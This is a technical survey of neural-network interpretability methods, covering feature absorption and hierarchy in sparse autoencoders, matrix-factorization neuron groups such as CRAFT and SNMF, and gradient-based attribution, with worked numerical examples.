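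Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Training a larger dictionary to get finer features therefore makes the broad ones less reliable. This matters most when someone uses a feature to detect, for example, biased or deceptive behaviour. The measured rates are probably too low, because the method misses cases in which several features share the absorbed concept or the main feature is only weakened. The rates also come from one unusual concept, spelling, and may not hold for concepts such as "animal".

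### When one shared feature is cheaper

Sparsity can also have the opposite effect, merging narrow features into a broad one. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) work out when sparsity favors this. They call it absorption too, although here the "dog" and "cat" features are absorbed into "animal". They acknowledge that their result doesn't predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measured.

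In their model, the broad concept has a direction $v$, and each narrow concept $i$ has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. The vectors $v$ and $r_i$ have length 1 and are all at right angles, so $\alpha$ measures how much the narrow concepts differ. If $k$ of them are present at once, the activation vector is:

$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

Suppose each active feature costs $\lambda$. Separate features for the narrow concepts rebuild $x$ exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single feature along $v$ costs only $\lambda$ but loses every $\alpha r_i$, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The two options cost the same when $\lambda k = \lambda + \alpha^2 k$, which gives the threshold:

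$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Above this threshold, the shared feature gives a lower loss. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 when two animals are present and 0.33 when four are. When only one is present, the shared feature never gives a lower loss, because it adds the same penalty $\lambda$ and still leaves an error. Merging should therefore be most common among similar concepts that often occur together.

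In simulations, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. This mostly confirms the algebra, since the simulation directly compared the same two quantities as the formula. SAEs trained on the simulated data are a better test, and they switched about where the formula predicted in 12 of 16 settings.

The evidence from a real model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues took families of related nouns and expected those with higher thresholds to show less merging in Pythia-160m, a small open model. Their preregistered test required a correlation of −0.6 or below, but the result was +0.41. They traced this to differences in family size and developed another measure, which compares how closely the dictionary's directions match the broad concept and the narrow ones. On new families, it gave correlations of −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another. They had fixed the measure before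 scoring those families, and random groupings of nouns didn't reproduce the result, so it deserves some weight. However, they tested it only on this model, and its SAEs used a top-k rule instead of the penalty the formula assumes.

### Looking for one correct dictionary

If dictionaries of different sizes contain different features, perhaps one size is right. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's "true features". Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical and require it to be unique and complete, with atomic features, meaning ones that don't break down into simpler features.

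They tested completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller dictionary already has a similar feature, the reconstruction gets worse because the same information is added twice. For example, two "animal" features at strength 1 add up to an animal component of 2. They then have to swap the new feature for its counterpart instead of adding it. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For GPT-2, a feature counted as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

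By this method, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary also did noticeably worse on inputs where this feature was active. Leask and colleagues then moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288. Adding the new features improved the reconstruction but raised the number of features active per token. Replacing existing features with similar ones from the larger dictionary also improved the reconstruction and usually lowered that number. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, but much of what the larger ones added was a more economical representation of the same information.

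Training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first tests whether those features are atomic. This meta-SAE rebuilds each of 49,152 feature directions from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-features, with about four active at a time. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Given descriptions of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

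The meta-features resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. Larger dictionaries thus contain many combinations of the features that smaller ones list separately, which is called feature composition. Training for sparsity again causes this, because it favors one active "Einstein" feature over several active features for its parts.

Leask and colleagues conclude that increasing the size is unlikely to lead to a canonical dictionary, and they advise trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Their evidence that the dictionaries are incomplete is strong for the sizes they tested, but they did not test the very large ones that some companies have trained. Their evidence that features are not atomic is less conclusive, because the meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so a good part of each feature may not break down in this way. Both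 results concern SAEs with the standard training objective, and another objective might do better.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the stitching experiments, blame the objective. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains dictionaries of several sizes at once, each contained in the next. For Gemma-2-2B the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features must rebuild the input as well as they can on their own, then the first 6,144 must do so, and so on. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of sizes and $0{:}m$ for the first $m$ features, the loss is:

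$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\lVert x - \big(W^{\text{dec}}_{0:m}\, f(x)_{0:m} + b_{\text{dec}}\big) \big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term is a small auxiliary loss that top-k SAEs also use, to revive features that have stopped activating.

The dog example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "animal" and only the next one adds "dog". If "animal" is active on dogs, the smallest dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If "animal" is inactive on dogs, the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 2. Absorption would still reduce the sparsity penalty by 0.06, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction error.

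With an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one feature per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-feature dictionary had a feature for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-feature dictionary, that feature stopped responding to "Lily" once the name had its own feature. A 25,000-feature Matryoshka dictionary also had a feature for "Lily" but kept the broad feature intact.

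The method has modest drawbacks. Its reconstructions account for 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%, and training takes about 50% longer. Three nested sizes gave better predictions from the rebuilt activations than ten did, but more absorption, while ten reduced absorption only slightly and made the features harder to describe. On models trained only to play chess or Othello, the method had no clear advantage.

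Matryoshka SAEs reduce the composition problem but don't eliminate it. A meta-SAE accounted for 42% of the variation in a Matryoshka dictionary's directions, compared with 55% for a BatchTopK dictionary of the same size. Martin-Linares and Ling add that features can still be redundant and can differ between training runs. To address this, they train a Matryoshka SAE repeatedly. After each round, they keep the smallest set of broad features that accounts for 90% of the estimated effect on the model's next-token predictions, and start the next round with those features' encoder weights. They ran seven rounds, and 197 features were kept after both of the last two.

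Matryoshka training also doesn't make most features interpretable. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied it to MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. A language model described the features, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted when the feature would be active. Of 16,384 features, only 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Among the 61 best, they counted seven apparent repeats, including two features for a raised diaphragm. But the model that wrote the descriptions was given only text, so features that respond to something in the X-ray may have scored badly for that reason.

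### Matching pursuit

A Matryoshka SAE still computes all its feature activations in one step. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace the encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks one feature at a time. It starts with the residual $r_0 = x$, the part of the input still to be explained. At each step it selects the feature whose direction $D_j$ has the largest dot product with the residual, and subtracts that feature's contribution:

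$$j_t = \arg\max_j\, D_j \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (D_{j_t} \cdot r_t)\, D_{j_t}$$

Suppose the input is (1, 0.6), and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for "animal" and (0, 1) for what sets dogs apart. The algorithm selects "animal" first because it has the larger dot product with the input, then subtracts its contribution. This leaves (0, 0.6), which the dog feature accounts for. The remainder after each step is at right angles to the feature just selected, which suits hierarchies in which the specific detail is independent of the general concept.

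Costa and colleagues tested this on 20 artificial concepts. Eleven were broad, and three of those had three narrower concepts each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed the broad concepts into the narrow ones. The Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate but distorted the relations within a level, so that sibling concepts pointed partly away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered both kinds of structure as long as the siblings didn't overlap too much.

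Matching pursuit also lets a researcher run more steps after training to get a more detailed description of an input, and the reconstruction error never rises. Top-k SAEs can get worse when someone changes $k$ after training. On four image models, matching pursuit rebuilt activations more accurately than other SAEs with the same number of active features.

Matching pursuit's success on artificial hierarchies did not carry over to a language model. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of SAE on GPT-2 Small, each with about 24,000 features. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions but did significantly worse than a plain top-k SAE on splitting and absorption, and its features were harder to describe. Costa and colleagues had presented it as a way to test assumptions about how concepts are arranged, not as a better SAE for general use.

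### Linking broad features to narrow ones

Neither Matryoshka training nor matching pursuit records which narrow features belong to which broad one. Researchers usually work this out afterwards by looking for pairs in which the narrow feature is active only when the broad one is. Cao and colleagues show that unrelated features can also meet this criterion. One feature, mainly active on words such as "today" and "morning", was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for political parties would count as a special case of the time feature. Another feature had no discernible meaning but was active on a fifth of all tokens, and it qualified as the broad feature for many unrelated narrow ones.

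They therefore add a second condition. A linear probe finds the direction $d^*$ that best detects the narrow concept, and both the parent's direction $d_p$ and the child's direction $d_c$ must point partly along it. The score is the smaller of the two dot products, $\min(d^*\!\cdot d_c,\; d^*\!\cdot d_p)$. The time feature scored low for the political one.

The Tree SAE builds the links into the dictionary. It arranges the features in layers and gives each feature below the top layer a parent in a higher one. If $p(i)$ is the parent of feature $i$, then:

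$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f_{p(i)}^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If "dog" is a child of "animal", it cannot be active while "animal" is inactive, so it cannot absorb "animal". The loss resembles the Matryoshka loss in that the top layer has to reconstruct the input alone, then the top two layers together, and so on. This encourages the parent's direction to contribute to the child's concept. During training, the software periodically reassigns children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens to parents that accumulate more reconstruction error while active.

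On GPT-2 Small, the Tree SAE roughly matched the Matryoshka SAE on splitting and absorption, did slightly worse on composition, and reconstructed the activations more accurately. It also found many more parent-child pairs that met both conditions, but this comparison favours the Tree SAE because Cao and colleagues designed its training around those conditions. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, which suggests they cover different cases. One tree separated company names from a more general feature and then divided them further.

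The rigid structure has drawbacks. A child under an unsuitable parent has few chances to activate, and the Tree SAE had more permanently inactive features than the other types. Some of its pairs still failed the second condition. Each feature also has only one parent, so a tree would have to place "Einstein" under only one of science, fame or Germany, although the meta-SAE found all three in the same feature.

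## Grouping neurons and channels

A feature dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, and researchers need a large sample of activations to train one. Summarizing a network's activations on a single image is quicker. Many channels are active at the same positions in the image, so a user can treat them as one unit, called a neuron group. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues find these groups by matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones.

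### Factoring one image's activations

The first step is to flatten the three-dimensional block of activations into a matrix $A$ with one row per position and one column per channel. For GoogLeNet's mixed4d layer, $A$ has 196 rows and 528 columns. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) then looks for two matrices with no negative entries whose product is as close as possible to $A$:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \lVert A - UW \rVert^2$$

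The user chooses the number of groups. Each group has a column in $U$, which gives its strength at every position, and a row in $W$, which gives its mix of channels. Finding the exact best solution is impractical for large matrices, so software usually adjusts $U$ with $W$ fixed, then $W$ with $U$ fixed, and repeats until the error stops falling.

Suppose a layer has only four positions and three channels:

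$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0\\ 4&2&0\\ 0&0&3\\ 2&1&3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 2&0\\ 0&1\\ 1&1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0\\ 0&0&3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first group combines channels 1 and 2 in a ratio of two to one. Its column, (1, 2, 0, 1), gives the group's strength at each of the four positions, so it is strongest at position 2 and absent at position 3. The second group contains only channel 3 and is present at positions 3 and 4. Position 4 contains both groups, which a method that assigned each position to exactly one cluster could not represent. To display a group, software can draw its column as a heatmap over the photograph and generate a feature visualization for its mix of channels.

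In this example the two factors hold 14 numbers and the original holds 12, so the factorization saves no space. In mixed4d, six groups need 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488, about 4% as many. A real layer never factors exactly, though, and the display omits the part of the activations that the six groups miss.

Banning negative numbers makes the groups easier to read because they can't cancel each other out. Without the ban, the first group in the example could have been (2, 1, 3), with position 1 described as that group minus (0, 0, 3). Channel 3 would then appear in the description of a position where it was inactive. GoogLeNet's activations are never negative, so the ban does little harm there. Olah and colleagues found that the ban made the groups less efficient at representing the activations but more independent and meaningful. They report this from experience and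 did not measure it.

A matrix can also have several equally good factorizations. For example, if two positions have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) across two channels, one exact factorization makes each channel its own group, and another makes each position its own group.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tested NMF on a case with a known answer. They built a layer of 28 stripe detectors that differed in stripe spacing, angle, and the placement of light and dark. Independent component analysis, a related method that allows negative values, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis recovered two, and NMF recovered none, whether it used three components or six. Dey and colleagues suspect that NMF failed because it doesn't allow negative values. They were looking for properties that vary continuously,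 such as angle, but an NMF group can only range from absent to strongly present, which suits parts of objects better. They also judged success by looking at generated images themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have seen what they expected. Still, the test suggests that a readable set of groups does not prove that the layer is organized that way.

### Choosing what to factor

The matrix can contain gradients or attributions instead of activations. Olah and colleagues choose among the three by the same criteria they give for a shortlist. Activations show what the network detected, gradients (the rates at which the output would change if each activation rose) show what would change the output, and attributions show what caused the output.

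A simple estimate of a channel's attribution is its activation times its gradient. For example, one can compute this estimate for each of three channels at one position in a photograph of a Labrador whose snout is behind a ball.

| Channel | Activation | Gradient for "Labrador retriever" | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Snout | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Floppy ear | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A factorization of activations would prioritize reproducing the grass channel, which has the largest value in the activation column. A factorization of gradients would prioritize the snout channel, even though the network did not detect a snout, and a factorization of attributions would have only the ear channel left to reproduce. A user can also combine the three objectives. Gradients and attributions can be negative, however, so ordinary NMF cannot be applied to them directly. The groups that Olah and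 colleagues display come from activations.

### Fitting the groups of one layer to the next

If a user factors two layers separately, the groups in one layer may not match those in the other. One group in the earlier layer might contribute to both a dog's head and the background in the later layer, which makes it hard to follow how the network assembled the head.

Olah and colleagues make the groups compatible by starting from the later layer. For each activation in the earlier layer, they estimate its attribution to each of the later layer's $N$ groups. They then split the activation into $N$ parts, in proportion to the absolute values of those attributions, and put the parts in separate columns. With six groups in the later layer, mixed4d's 528 columns would become 3,168. They factor this wider matrix, then merge each channel's columns back together.

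Suppose the later groups are "head" and "background", and an earlier channel for fine curved lines has an activation of 6 at two positions, one on the dog's ear and one on the grass. On the ear, the channel's attributions are 2 to the head and 1 to the background, so the 6 is split into 4 and 2. On the grass, they are 0 and 3, so the 6 is split into 0 and 6. The two positions had the same value in that channel before the split but have different values after it, so the factorization tends to put the ear's lines and the grass's lines in different groups.

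Because the split uses absolute values, a channel that suppresses the head counts as much as one that supports it. Olah and colleagues were not confident that this was the best way to define compatibility and expected someone to replace it.

### Why the groups belong to one image

The maps in $U$ apply only to the photograph they came from. The channel mixes in $W$ may also generalize poorly, because NMF fits them to that photograph alone. For example, if an ear and a snout always appear side by side in the photograph, a single group can cover both, and that group will fit badly when another photograph shows an ear alone.

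In the small example, channels 1 and 2 were always active in a ratio of two to one. Suppose a position in a new image has the activations (1, 2, 0). The closest fit from the old groups is 0.8 times the first group, or (1.6, 0.8, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1.8 out of a total squared activation of 5. Olah and colleagues therefore compute new groups for every image. The third group in one photograph is unrelated to the third group in the next, so a user cannot learn a fixed vocabulary of groups the way they can with channels or dictionary features.

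### CRAFT: groups that hold across a class

One remedy is to factor activations from many images at once. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) does this for one class at a time. It collects the images that the model assigned to the class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the model rather than the labels. It takes random crops from these images, enlarges each crop to the usual input size and runs it through the network up to a chosen layer. Averaging each channel over all positions gives one row of numbers per crop.

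NMF then factors the matrix of crops by channels into 25 groups, which Fel and colleagues call concepts. The channel mixes $W$ form a bank that stays fixed. To describe a new image with activations $a$, the software only has to find the strengths $u$:

$$\min_{u \ge 0} \lVert a - uW \rVert^2$$

For the class "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. The researchers named them after looking at the crops where each concept was strongest. The method can also explain mistakes. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow. A heatmap alone would have shown that the area around the legs mattered, but not why.

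#### Dividing a concept

Images of the same class have increasingly similar activations near the end of a classifier, so several concepts may merge into one that makes no sense to a viewer. To separate them, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the unclear concept is strongest and factors their activations from an earlier layer, which gives sub-concepts. The user can repeat this for any concept that remains unclear, so granularity can differ from one concept to another.

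Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts on 36 machine learning experts and 37 non-experts. Participants saw five image crops and had to pick the one from a different concept. Accuracy was higher for sub-concepts than for the original concepts, rising from 70.2% to 74.8% among experts and from 61.1% to 67.0% among non-experts. Only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant. In another task, participants chose whether a crop fit better with a sub-concept or its parent, and they picked the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smaller set of similar pictures will usually look like a closer match.

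#### Measuring a concept's importance

A concept that people recognize may not matter to the model. To check, CRAFT multiplies each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score $Y$. After many repetitions, it computes how much of the variation in $Y$ depends on concept $i$, a quantity known as the total Sobol index:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

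Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random multipliers except the one for concept $i$. If the score were $3M_1 + M_2$, the variances of the two terms would be in a ratio of nine to one, and the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. When concepts interact, each concept's index includes the interaction, so the indices can add up to more than 1.

When Fel and colleagues removed the concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the index's ranking than with an older gradient-based one. The test is similar to how the index works, so it somewhat favours the index.

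#### Whether the explanations help people

The more demanding test measured whether CRAFT helps people predict a classifier's answers. Participants studied images with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers on new images without an explanation. A score of 1 means they did as well as people who had seen no explanations.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaf types | Kit fox or red fox |
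|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE, an earlier concept method | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with a heatmap for each concept | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT was clearly the most useful method for working out how the model told huskies from wolves, a task built around a known bias. On the leaf task, it barely beat the best heatmaps. On the fox task, where the aim was to understand complicated errors, people who saw the concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. The groups were small (22 to 32 people for each version of CRAFT), but the fox result suggests that a coherent set of concepts can leave out whatever drives a model's errors.

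Like any NMF method, CRAFT can produce different factorizations on different runs. Fel and colleagues saw little variation between runs but cannot guarantee this consistency. The method also needs enough images of the class.

In a later thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) treats the extraction step in all these methods as dictionary learning. In this view, NMF groups are the same kind of object as SAE features, except that CRAFT's dictionary is short, covers one class and allows only non-negative mixes of channels.

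### NeuroCartography: clustering channels by what they detect

Factorization groups channels by how their activations add up. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) instead looks for channels in the same layer that detect the same thing, such as the faces of different dog breeds. It uses GoogLeNet and all 1.2 million ImageNet training images.

The method first lists the 200 images that activate each channel most strongly. It measures the similarity of two channels by dividing the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. But two channels can share images without detecting the same thing, since objects such as cars and roads often appear together. A second stage therefore compares where in an image the channels are active, again dividing the overlap by the combined area. This separates car and road channels, which are active in different parts of the same images.

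Comparing every pair of channels would take time that grows with the square of their number. Park and colleagues avoid this by hashing, which gives similar channels matching labels. The software shuffles all the images into a random order and records which of a channel's 200 images comes first. The chance that two channels have the same first image equals their similarity $s$. If a label consists of $m$ such records and the software makes $b$ labels, the chance that two channels match on at least one whole label is:

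$$1 - (1 - s^m)^b$$

The first stage is permissive, with $m = 3$ and $b = 2{,}000$. Channels that share 36 of their 200 images have a similarity of only about 0.1 but match about 86% of the time, while channels that share 10 match about 3% of the time. The second stage is much stricter, with $m = 15$ and $b = 20$. On a given image, an overlap of 0.9 almost always produces a match, and an overlap of 0.5 almost never does. However, the software checks up to 100 images per group, and a match on any one of them is enough.

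A user who selects the class "Maltese dog" sees the most important groups of channels for that class as circles connected by lines. The user can open the "dog face" group to see example patches for each of its channels. A separate map places channels close together if the same images often activate them, so a channel for furry bodies appears near one for dog faces even though the two concepts are different.

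NeuroCartography either puts a channel in a group or leaves it out, whereas NMF gives each channel a weight in every group. This makes NeuroCartography's groups simpler but less suited to polysemantic channels. Unlike CRAFT, it measures a group's importance by counting the images of a class for which a channel is among the five most active in its layer, then averaging these counts over at most ten members of the group. A group can therefore rank highly without affecting the model's answer.

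### Neuron groups in language models

Transformer neurons can have negative activations, which rules out ordinary NMF. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use semi-non-negative matrix factorization (SNMF), which keeps only half of the restriction. Shafran and colleagues published the work at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. They record the activations of all $d$ neurons in an MLP block on $n$ tokens and factor them as:

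$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Z \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times k}, \quad Y \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times n}_{\ge 0}$$

Each column of $Z$ is one group, a weighted mix of neurons whose weights may be negative. Each column of $Y$ gives the nonnegative strengths of the $k$ groups on one token. For the two larger models in the study, the software keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in each group and sets the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves about 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons in each group.

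Both matrices are directly useful. The rows of $Y$ identify the tokens on which a group was strongest, so a researcher can see what it responds to without searching for examples. And since every neuron $j$ has a fixed output vector, the weights $z_j$ also give the group's effect on the residual stream:

$$f = \sum_j z_j \, w_{\text{out},j}$$

#### Comparison with SAEs

Shafran and colleagues ran SNMF on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, using 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote about 20 concepts. They compared 100 SNMF groups per layer with three alternatives: features from large published SAEs, SAEs of 100 features trained on the same sentences, and difference-in-means. Difference-in-means, which needs labelled data, averages the activations on 72 sentences that express a concept and subtracts the average on 72 that don't.

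The first test was whether a group was more active on new sentences that matched its description than on unrelated ones. More than three quarters of the groups passed. The published SAEs did about as well, and the small SAEs did worse.

The methods differed more in steering. The researchers gave Llama and Gemma the words "I think that" and amplified one group or feature while the model continued the sentence. They tried seven strengths in both directions. GPT-4o-mini then scored how well each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2, and the final score combined the two. SNMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means.

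The absolute scores were low. In Llama, the average was 0.10 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The comparison with SAEs also has weaknesses. The features from the published SAEs were a random sample from dictionaries built to cover all kinds of text, while the SNMF groups came from a small set of sentences written to illustrate clear concepts. The small SAEs had the same data as SNMF, but Shafran and colleagues found them hard to train on so little of it and trained 252 to find usable ones. The results support using SNMF when a researcher has a few hundred sentences and wants at most a few hundred groups. Nobody has yet shown that it works with thousands of groups, and the study tested no more than 500.

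#### A hierarchy of neuron groups

SNMF can also factor the groups it finds into fewer, broader ones. Shafran and colleagues started with 400 groups from GPT-2 Small on sentences about units of time, then reduced them to 200, 100 and 50. Groups for single days merged into groups for the middle or end of the week, which then merged into one group for days in general. Feature splitting in SAEs goes in the opposite direction, from broad features to narrower ones.

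The seven weekday groups shared a core of neurons, and each also had some of its own. To see what these did, the researchers amplified them separately in GPT-2 Large after "I think that" and measured the change in the logit of each day's name. Amplifying the core raised all seven logits, by between 4.7 and 6.0. The neurons specific to one day had a narrower effect:

| Day whose own neurons were amplified | Change for that day | Range of changes for the other six days |
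|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Each set raised its own day and lowered all the others, with two exceptions between neighbouring days. Thursday's neurons also raised Wednesday, and Saturday's also raised Sunday. Tuesday's neurons worked mainly by suppressing the other six days.

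Shafran and colleagues take this as a sign that feature splitting reflects how the model builds narrow concepts from shared neurons, and isn't necessarily a by-product of SAE training. The weekday result supports this view, because amplifying the neurons changed the output as expected. This view is compatible with the finding that the sparsity penalty causes splitting and absorption, since a model could reuse neurons in this way while the penalty determines which combinations become separate SAE features.

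Their evidence that such hierarchies are common is less convincing. On 873 sentences about objects and their parts, they compared the tokens that each broad group promoted with those its narrower groups promoted. The broad groups promoted 46% of the narrower groups' tokens in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly chosen groups. But the second factorization fits the broad groups to reconstruct the narrow ones, so some overlap would appear whatever the network did, and random groups don't control for that. Even with this advantage, the broad groups missed more than half of the tokens that the narrow ones promoted.

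## Attribution: measuring how one part affects another

CRAFT ranks its concepts by repeatedly changing their strengths at random. This would be far too slow for the neurons of a large language model. Qwen3-8B produces 44 million activations on a 100-token prompt, and changing them one at a time would take 44 million runs of the model. Gradient-based attribution methods estimate the effects of all these changes together, often from a single backward pass (one run of backpropagation).

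### Activation times gradient

The simplest estimate is the one applied earlier to the photograph of the Labrador, a neuron's activation $a_i$ times the gradient of the output $y$ with respect to that activation:

$$A_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

The output is usually the logit of a class or token. It can also be the difference between two logits, such as those for "is" and "are", which leaves out neurons that raise both equally. All the displays in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* use this estimate, though Olah and colleagues note that almost any other attribution method could replace it.

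Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 2, and another has an activation of 2 and a gradient of −1. Their attributions are 6 and −2, so the first raises the output and the second lowers it. The pair's attribution is the sum, 4, because reducing both activations by 1% lowers the output by about 0.03 × 2 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.04, which is 1% of 4.

The same rule covers a group of any size. If $a$ holds the members' activations and $g$ their gradients, the group's attribution is the dot product $a \cdot g$. An NMF group with strength $u$ at some position and channel mix $w$ adds $u\,w$ to the activations there, so its attribution is $u\,(w \cdot g)$. A dictionary feature works the same way, with its direction in place of $w$. The part of the activations that the groups or features fail to reconstruct also has an attribution, which a display of the groups alone omits. Summing can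 also hide large effects, since two neurons with attributions of 50 and −50 form a group that has an attribution of zero.

### By position, by channel and from layer to layer

Each class has 103,488 attributions in mixed4d, one per neuron. Summing them over the 528 channels gives a score for each of the 196 positions, and summing them over positions gives a score for each channel.

Attribution scores for each position can be shown as a heatmap, or saliency map, which usually colours the pixels of the input image. Olah and colleagues object that a single pixel means little without its neighbours, and that the map covers only one class at a time. They instead compute the attribution of each hidden-layer position to all 1,000 classes, then compress those numbers into a colour. A user who points at a position sees which classes it supports most. But if ears and fur are both present at a position,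 their attributions merge into one score.

The ears and the fur get separate channel scores. The display shows feature visualizations of the channels that contributed most, so the user can see which features mattered but not where. Pointing at a channel shows a heatmap of its activations, but this only partly recovers the location, because a channel can be active in places where it contributes nothing to the class.

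Even the two sets of totals together can leave the details open. Imagine a photograph of a dog beside a tennis ball, with these attributions to the class "tennis ball":

| Position | Possibility A: fuzzy texture | Possibility A: round shape | Possibility B: fuzzy texture | Possibility B: round shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ball | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Every position and every channel totals 2 in both cases, although the network used the dog's fur and the ball's shape in A, and the dog's round head and the ball's fuzz in B.

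Layer-to-layer attribution uses the same formula but replaces the output with a unit, position or channel in a later layer. A user who selects a channel can see which earlier channels contributed to it and which later ones it supported. For example, they can trace a channel that detects dog heads back to channels that detect curves and textures.

Olah and colleagues corrected the position scores in GoogLeNet. The network's max-pooling steps keep only the largest activation in each small patch, so the gradient gives all the credit to that activation. If two activations are 5 and 4.9, the first gets all the credit and the second gets none, which fills the heatmap with noise and checkerboard patterns. Olah and colleagues split the credit in proportion to the activations, so these two would get about half each, and cancelled out the checkerboards. Their heatmaps are easier to read but no longer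 show the network's exact gradients.

### Where the linear estimate fails

Activation times gradient is exact when the output is a weighted sum of the activations. Adjacent layers come close to this, but over longer distances units interact. Take a network that computes

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

with both inputs at 1, so that the output is 1. Raising either input slightly raises the output by the same amount, so both gradients are 1 and both attributions are 1. They add up to 2, twice the output.

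The total is too high because the estimate extends the slope at the current input all the way down to zero, although the output is flat for much of that distance. The scores are wrong only as shares of the output. Each score of 1 is the correct effect of removing that input alone, which lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The estimate can also be too low. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though the output depends entirely on $x$.

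Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the two-input example, both inputs rise together from a baseline of zero. The gradient is 0 until they reach 0.5 and 1 after that, so it averages 0.5 and each input gets an attribution of 0.5.

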